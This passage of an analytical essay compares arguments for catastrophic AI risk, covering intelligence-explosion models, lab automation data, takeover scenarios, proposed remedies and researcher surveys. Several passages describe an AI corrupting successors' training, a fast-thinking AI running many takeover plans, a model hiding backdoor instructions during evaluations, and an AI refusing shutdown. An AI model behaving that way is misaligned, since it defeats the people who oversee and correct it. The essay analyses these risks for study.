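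The projection depends heavily on which doubling rate continues. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 was 11.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every three months, it will reach about 2,900 hours by June 2028, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 120 hours, or three weeks.

Chan and colleagues warn of three consequences. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them. People could lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee research, and a misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors. A company or state with a small lead could turn it into overwhelming power. Chan and colleagues note several reservations, including that machines might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, and that AI might also speed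 up work on safety.

The authors may not all expect an intelligence explosion soon. Hinton said in June that AI would probably close the gap with Albert Einstein within 20 years, but "maybe not in the next few years" (Fortune, 2026). Chan and colleagues state that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, although they think newer systems are approaching that level.

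### How strong the feedback must be

Chan and colleagues use a simple model from economics for the case in which AI does all the research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up research. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, which is the kind of difficulty Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind.

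Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Estimates from earlier AI research, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares their case with two weaker ones, keeping β the same:

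| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 … | about 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 … | 3.4 years |
| about 0.6 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.7, 10.1 … | 12.6 years |

In the top row, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. By then, software would be about 500 times better, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible without more hardware.

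The value of r is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of them extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. A λ of 1.40 also implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated r.

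Experiments also need computing power. If they must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed.

Training time is another constraint. In the top row the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. If the top row continued for ever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues point out is physically impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth of this unbounded kind requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. He adds that growth can be faster than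 exponential without being unbounded in this way, so an acceleration could be dangerous even if it never matched Good's description.

### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight. By August the figure was 26%, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

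These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold speed-up in its own progress. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and that it was not inevitable.

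Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback itself. They avoid treating full automation as enough for an explosion, since research can still slow down as ideas get harder to find. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no additional people or computing power, and conclude that this requires

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of software on AI > 1

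They put the return to research, their counterpart of r, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This is lower than the values Chan and colleagues use. They estimate the last term at 6.5, meaning that software about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many AI tests. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

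To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

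Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports are also a weak measure, since a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI tools made them less productive.

The average could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation also omits revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips.

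Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at making programs more efficient, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, without becoming much better at biology or business. An AI that improved only in this way would have less power to resist people. But Cunningham and colleagues note that it might also discover a learning method that carried over to everything else.

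Outsiders also question the companies' motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's claims along with sincere belief. It also quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, on the shortage of data and computing power as an obstacle.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate. Regulators who wait for a visible acceleration might therefore act too late.

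In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would limit the feedback loop by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reported, citing Reuters, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

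A two-week wait would currently add only about 15% to a three-month training run. If the time between models shrank to two weeks, the same wait would double that time. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, however capable they became, although the previous model could keep working during the wait.

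## Premises kept, changed and dropped

Rapid self-improvement is one of the seven premises of the classical superintelligence argument. The scientists have kept some of these premises, changed others and dropped the rest. The table below marks a premise "asserted" if a writer states it more or less in full, "weakened" if the writer keeps only part of it or states it more cautiously, "unused" if the writer's argument doesn't rely on it, and "rejected" if the writer thinks it false or very doubtful.

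Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their column relies on MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement they wrote with colleagues the same year. Bostrom's column relies on two summaries of his 2014 book: John Danaher's on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) and the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*.

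| Premise | Bostrom | Yudkowsky and Soares | Russell | Bengio | Hinton | Dietterich and Horvitz | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines beyond human level | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Unused | Unused |
| 2. Rapid self-improvement | Asserted | Asserted | Unused | Weakened | Weakened | Rejected | Unused |
| 3. Goal independence | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Weakened | Unused | Unused | Unused |
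| 4. Shared subgoals | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Unused | Unused |
| 5. Goals hard to specify and instil | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Weakened | Weakened |
| 6. Lasting takeover | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Weakened | Asserted | Weakened | Unused |
| 7. Extinction and the lost future | Asserted | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Unused | Unused |

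| Writer | Source of the marks |
|---|---|
| Bostrom | Philosophical Disquisitions and the argument map |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | MIRI |
| Russell | *Human Compatible* for 1 to 6, his 2023 Senate testimony for 7 |
| Bengio | His two posts of 2023, and Chan and colleagues for 2 |
| Hinton | His 2023 Toronto abstract for 1, 3 and 6, Chan and colleagues for 2, Fortune for 4, IBTimes UK for 5, and quotations in MIRI for 7 |
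| Dietterich and Horvitz | *Rise of Concerns about AI* |
| Amodei and colleagues | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |

Russell, Bengio and Hinton all keep premises 1, 4 and 5. Only Dietterich and Horvitz rejected a premise outright, that of rapid self-improvement, and Horvitz has since signed the 2026 paper that treats it as a serious possibility. The widest differences are over where goals come from, how a takeover would happen and what people would lose.

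### Where the goals come from

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Showing that sufficient intelligence brings good motives would refute it. Quillette (2024), in an outline of his argument, explains "orthogonal" as "at variance with" human goals, which is a common misreading. Bostrom claims only that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a superintelligence could be kind as well as cruel.

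Russell accepts the orthogonality thesis, but his argument relies on a more ordinary premise, that people supply a machine's objective and nearly always leave something out. In *Human Compatible* he remarks that engineers working in the standard model take the thesis for granted, because a learning algorithm will accept any reward they give it. Similarly, a passenger can send a self-driving car to any address, and making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. Russell's argument would fail if people could write complete objectives, or if trained systems didn't pursue the objectives people gave them.

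Of the two difficulties in premise 5, MIRI calls instilling a goal more fundamental than choosing the right one. It thinks Russell's comparison of AI to a genie that grants wishes literally is too optimistic, because developers can't yet give a system a goal of their choosing. They can only reward behaviour, and the goals the network develops may have little to do with the reward.

This claim rests mainly on an analogy with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book suggests that an AI could end up with a preference as far from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

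The analogy to evolution shows that selecting for a result doesn't always produce a desire for it. It is weaker support for the claim that training will almost certainly fail to produce the intended goals. Evolution also gave most parents a strong love for their children, which is fairly close to what it selected for. Developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a partly trained model and change their method. MIRI itself grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

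It also argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people. This is a good answer to the view that our ignorance makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. But, like Turner's theorem, the argument is based on a count of possible goals, not of the goals that training would produce.

Bengio's claim in his FAQ is more limited than either. His argument requires only that one bad combination of goal and intelligence is feasible and that someone is careless or malicious enough to produce it.

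### One machine or many

In Danaher's summary, the takeover Bostrom describes depends on one superintelligence arriving before any other. It could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence and form a "singleton", a single power with no rival, which would shape the future of all intelligent life that began on Earth. This makes premise 6 depend on premise 2. A lead of six months is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something its rivals can't undo.

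MIRI relies on speed instead of the order of arrival. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people do. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments wouldn't run 10,000 times as fast, just as a shopper whose car is 100 times faster still has to queue in the store. It expects fast thinkers to plan as space probe designers do, with many cheap simulations before an expensive launch, and to favour tiny machines or microbes, which they could test quickly.

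MIRI adds that the system could prepare many plans at once and needs only one to work. If each of 50 plans had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This assumes that the plans succeed or fail independently. But a failed attack would warn people that they had an enemy, which would make the machine's remaining plans less likely to succeed.

The scientists' versions involve more people and more machines. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues imagined AI systems forming coalitions with people and with other AI systems, and people handing over influence without any plot. Bengio's scenario of a malicious builder requires a machine that obeys. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) bases its whole argument on the idea that AI can be dangerous without rebelling. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, holds that the basic danger is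 the power superintelligence would confer and the dangerous technologies it would put within easier reach. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

A reader who is sure that no single machine could defeat everyone else has an answer to Bostrom's argument but not to Bengio's or Nielsen's. These broader arguments, however, reach less definite conclusions. A handover that takes twenty years gives people many chances to notice and reverse it, and a malicious attack need not leave any person or machine in permanent control. Bengio also sees some hope because many weaker people can act together to balance a powerful few, as they do in a democracy.

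### What people stand to lose

Only Bostrom counts the loss of the long-term future in full. About eight billion people are alive today, so a safety measure that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of them on average. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. The same measure would then save ten billion of those lives on average, more than the number of people now alive.

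Counting future lives makes even a tiny probability decisive. It also makes the argument easy to resist for people who don't think possible people count this way, and for people who distrust any reasoning that lets a one-in-a-million chance outweigh everything else. A writer who counts only present lives has to show that the probability is substantial.

Bengio agrees that the size of the harm should count, but he rests his case on the belief of many experts that the probability is "far from negligible". He also separates "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a danger is broadly plausible but nobody knows the details, he thinks people should work them out rather than dismiss it.

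His list of catastrophes is wider than Bostrom's in another way, because it includes severe damage to human rights and democracy even if everyone survives. He calls survival "a low bar". He thinks it would be a mistake to ignore either the risk of extinction or today's discrimination, just as people shouldn't ignore future sea levels because climate change is already causing droughts.

The wider list of harms affects which remedies are acceptable. Someone who cares only about survival might accept a worldwide surveillance state, an idea that Bengio cited from a 2019 article by Bostrom and rejected. Bengio treats democracy as something people could lose and as part of the protection against the other losses.

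MIRI agrees with Bostrom about nearly everything else, but *The Problem* doesn't appeal to the long-term future as he does. Its case rests on the death of everyone now alive, which is enough if the probability is as high as MIRI believes.

### "Could" and "will"

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky set a low bar for success in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that he would accept a method of building one powerful and useful AI if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that almost all of the difficulty lay in avoiding near-certain death for everyone, and that a little more effort could then bring the risk under 5%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the 2025 book, starts its account with Yudkowsky's post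 of 1 April 2022, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

Bostrom's book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. In the Quillette outline, his conclusion is that doom is "very likely" by default. In the argument map, existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself a serious possibility. The argument map's version is much easier to defend.

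Bengio's three claims of 2023 are about what "could" happen, whereas *The Problem* argues in roughly four steps that AI will pass the human level, will pursue goals, will have the wrong goals, and will then be willing and able to destroy humanity. The difference matters because the overall probability falls with each uncertain step. To reach 90% overall, the steps need an average probability of about 97% each. If each had a probability of 80%, the overall probability would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

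MIRI could fairly object to this calculation, since it says that many paths lead to the same catastrophe, so blocking one step on one path might not help. The objection works for the last step, because a much stronger opponent has many ways to win. It works less well for the third step, because every path depends on whether training instils roughly the right goals, which is a single question about a single technology.

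Bengio's "could" has the opposite weakness. Many things could happen that nobody prepares for, so his argument supports research and caution but doesn't establish how much of either is needed. Hinton's estimates fall between the two, though he hasn't settled on a single figure. MIRI quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number for governments to use, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

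### Remedies

Each remedy targets a different point in the argument. MIRI tries to make premise 1 false by ensuring that nobody builds the machine. It wants an effective worldwide ban until scientists agree that superintelligence won't destroy its makers. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch" for the industry. Governments would identify the companies involved, track the specialised chips, and allow advanced AI work only at a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI hopes that people who reject its forecast will still support the off switch because it would also help in smaller emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic.

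Russell wants to change how designers set objectives, which concerns premise 5. Bengio wants machines without goals, so that premise 4 no longer applies to them. Hinton accepts machines with goals and hopes to make them care about people. Each assumes that researchers have time to make his method work and that somebody can persuade or force everyone else to use it.

The argument by Amodei and colleagues needs the fewest premises, and their proposals are the most modest. They called for experiments on existing systems and did not ask for restrictions on building stronger ones. They worried about accidents partly because these could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems, a concern that barely appears in the older literature.

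In their 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues ask governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if tests find worrying abilities. They also want outside auditors to have full access from the start of development. Until the laws exist, they say, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what a company will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. They add that if safety proves too difficult, "extreme governance measures would be needed". MIRI believes it has already proved too difficult, so the two groups disagree more about the evidence than about what would follow from it.

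If the danger is the power itself, as Nielsen holds, a machine that reliably obeys its owner is still dangerous, and work on alignment may bring that power sooner. This objection applies to Russell's and Hinton's technical remedies, which concern the machine's goals, and to Bengio's Scientist AI, which a malicious person could misuse.

### Mutual criticism

MIRI's researchers respect Russell and quote him, but they think his remedy fails. Scott Alexander's 2022 post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out their criticism and includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. (CHAI is Russell's centre at Berkeley.) One criticism is that nobody knows how to put an assistance game into a modern neural network. Training rewards a network for its behaviour, and offers no place to specify a goal such as "maximise what this person wants".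 Yudkowsky said that researchers couldn't even make a network want paperclips, because they could reward it for what a webcam shows but not for the real paperclips.

Russell answered that this criticism applied only to deep learning. Programs such as AlphaZero combine a neural network with an old-fashioned search whose goal the programmers choose, and future systems might be similar. Yudkowsky accepted this for games, where programmers know the whole environment, but doubted it would carry over to a world full of things programmers can't define. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained neural networks to play an assistance game in Minecraft. That weakens the criticism, though programmers also know the whole Minecraft environment.

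In an assistance game, programmers don't write down human values, but they must still write a rule for learning them from behaviour, and that rule can be wrong too. Alexander points out that if the rule took his actions at face value, an AI might infer that he enjoys writing and deleting paragraphs while swearing at the keyboard.

Russell thought it unfair to say he had merely moved the problem. If a person asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number wrote a correct square-root algorithm instead, he said, nobody would make that complaint. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but denied that this helps with shutdown. He cited the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine with a slightly wrong rule learns what it can from people and then refuses to stop. Russell maintained that the machine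 would still let itself be switched off in the end.

A broader disagreement is over whether more funding would help. The *Science* paper says that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of the open problems, so more money may bring progress. MIRI says that it has studied the technical side for two decades and that the field is nowhere near a solution. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can recognise a bad proposal and many have reasons to oversell their own. MIRI has more experience of the problem than most of its critics, but a small group's failure to solve it is limited evidence about what a much larger group could do, especially since most of those twenty years came before the systems in question existed.

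Amodei and colleagues set extreme scenarios aside as needlessly speculative. They described MIRI's safety work as more philosophical than their own and noted that MIRI had so far given little attention to modern machine learning.

That description was fair in 2016 but is less fair now. *The Problem* discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback and the study of networks' inner workings. It also cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. Much of the rest still consists of comparisons, such as one with a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him but hasn't made it care whether he lives.

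MIRI holds that a theory of how superintelligent systems behave can be properly tested only once, when such a system has a real chance to take over. If that is right, people can't safely wait for the decisive evidence. MIRI also can't point to any past success of its method, so its confidence of over 90% has to come from reasoning and analogy. The scientists' more modest claims are easier to check on existing machines, and tests of reward hacking and shutdown have done so.

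### How independent the two literatures are

MIRI cites mainstream scientists to support its case. *The Problem* quotes Hinton, mentions that he and Bengio signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and cites Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than people. It even quotes Amodei on how soon dangerous systems might arrive. These scientists are only partly a second, independent group that has reached the same conclusion, though readers may see them that way.

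Bengio's 2023 post draws on the older literature. He cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about superintelligence, on reward tampering, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, on competition among AI systems. In arguing for machines without goals, he refers to work co-written by Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. The post also cites Russell and thanks Hinton for comments on the draft, and the FAQ repeats Hinton's argument about sharing knowledge, so the three scientists' arguments aren't independent of one another either.

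Russell's 2015 research priorities paper cited Omohundro and Bostrom, and his co-author Daniel Dewey had worked at Bostrom's institute. The 2016 paper on accidents largely avoided superintelligence, but its acknowledgements thank people who worried about it, including Dewey as well as Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, all three prominent in effective altruism. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, supported co-author Paul Christiano. David Krueger gave comments on the 2016 paper and on Bengio's 2023 post, and later co-authored the *Science* paper with Bengio, Hinton and Russell.

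It is not improper for people who study the same question to read each other's work and share drafts, but it affects how much their agreement should count. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false, and somebody starts out giving the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. After three independent endorsements, the odds are 27 to 9, or 75%. If the second and third experts simply repeat the first, the odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. The real case lies somewhere between full independence and simple repetition.

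These scientists' agreement is probably stronger independent evidence for some premises than for others. Hinton derived his argument for premise 1 from his own work on hardware and learning. Bengio thought for years that precautions were premature, then changed his mind about timelines because language models surprised him. A reluctant convert's view is better evidence than the view of someone who was always convinced. On premise 5, Russell draws on Wiener's 1960 warning, which predates the literature on superintelligence, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds regardless of who inspired it.

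The scientists' agreement is weaker evidence for premises 4 and 6. They took the idea of shared subgoals largely from Omohundro and Bostrom, so they were endorsing an existing argument rather than discovering it independently. Endorsement from competent judges still counts for something, but LeCun read the same argument and was not persuaded. A takeover would also depend on armies, laboratories, power grids and governments, and winning a Turing Award doesn't imply special knowledge of those.

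## How many researchers accept the premises

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about whether AI could escape human control, so a prizewinner's view is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Surveys of working researchers are better evidence, but they can measure three different things: whether researchers accept a premise, how probable they think the conclusion is, and whether they want more research on safety.

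Researchers' views on the premises need not match their estimates of the risk. A researcher may agree with Russell that objectives are nearly always incomplete and still put the chance of disaster at 1%, because she expects engineers to notice the mistakes and fix them. Another may find Russell's argument unconvincing but put the chance at 10% because he worries about terrorists using AI, and both may want more safety research.

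### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of such surveys. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents to the earlier surveys as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 round of the survey. They wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six conferences and journals, and 15% took part. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random part of the sample.

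AI Impacts published the newest round of its researcher survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. It then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers therefore predate the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's report that AI was leading a quarter of the company's research.

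### Which premises researchers accept

One set of questions tests premise 5, the difficulty of specifying goals, using Russell's own version of the argument. Respondents read a summary, including the line that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then said whether it pointed at an important problem. In the 2016 round, covered by *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 39% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, compared with 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. The rise since 2016 is substantial, but the difference between the last two figures means little because only some respondents saw the question.

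In 2023, 57% of respondents thought the problem Russell describes was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Both views are reasonable for someone who thinks the dangerous machines are decades away. Agreement may be slightly inflated, because respondents read Russell's argument without a critic's reply.

Premise 4, on shared subgoals, has less support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

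Machine learning researchers have been less dismissive of rapid self-improvement (premise 2) than Horvitz's 2009 panel was. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed them about a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. Each time, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Answers varied widely, and in 2016 half of the respondents put the chance at 40% or less.

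Newer evidence on this premise comes from small samples. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviews are useful for learning people's reasons, but 25 people are too few to show how common a view is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Even for a random sample, the margin of error on the 30% would be about nine points.

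On premise 1, AI Impacts has asked survey respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in the 2022 round, 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the newest round.

### Tools or agents

Severin Field wanted to know why experts disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them matter most here:

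| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
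| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the first three beliefs tend to go together, as do the last two. He called the clusters "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People closer to the tool view also wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists sooner.

These are loose tendencies, not two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views.

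Safety researchers and other researchers appear to disagree mostly about whether people could stop advanced machines, and much less about what those machines will tend to do. In the table, their average scores differ by more than 1.4 points on whether people can always turn a system off, but by less than 0.4 on self-preservation, the statement closest to premise 4. Russell and LeCun's main dispute in 2019 was also about whether people could stop such machines.

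Field also asked how well people knew the basic ideas of the safety literature:

| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Bostrom calls premise 4 instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but that figure counts only those who said they knew it at least fairly well. Respondents could accept the idea without knowing the term, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

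People who knew the concepts were more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But about 25 of the 111 people (23%) were familiar with it, so the 15% represents about four people. The safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, know the concepts and worry about the risks because of the work they chose, which could also explain part of the link between familiarity and worry.

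The causation could run the other way, with worried people seeking out the literature. Field's experiment gives some support to this. He asked participants for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but opinions barely changed, and Field could not establish that any of the texts had an effect. A short excerpt is a weak treatment, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a larger effect.

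### The probability of disaster

In one of its two questions about the conclusion, AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while the forecast date for such machines moved 13 years closer. Researchers evidently didn't think an earlier arrival made the outcome worse.

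In the other question, respondents directly estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% therefore covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

| Wording of the direct question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
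| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In the newest round, according to Portfolio, 51% gave at least 10% across the three wordings combined, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median answer to the general question in the top row rose from 5% to 10%.

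The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the newest round is better evidence that concern has lasted than that it has doubled. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when very few of them change their minds. For example, if 51 out of 101 people say 5% and 50 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if one person moves from 5% to 10%.

Researchers can also assign a high probability to the danger without thinking about it much. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI's ability to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Some respondents may think extinction is possible but distant, and others may have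 answered 10% to mean that they can't rule it out.

### How wording moves the answers

In the table of wordings, the second row's figures are higher than the first's for both 2022 and 2023. This is inconsistent, because every catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. The two questions went to different people, so no respondent gave contradictory answers, but mentioning loss of control evidently made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

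Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to the wording of the question. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047 and every *occupation* by 2116. Although occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. In the newest round, the gap was still 56 years.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions about extinction or something like it produced similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. That is some reassurance, but all four ask for a percentage and give nothing to compare it with. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some unlikely events.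 AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, so the effect on researchers is probably smaller.

### The people who didn't answer

If the respondents to the newest survey were a random sample of the field, the margin of error on the 51% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from the 90% who didn't reply.

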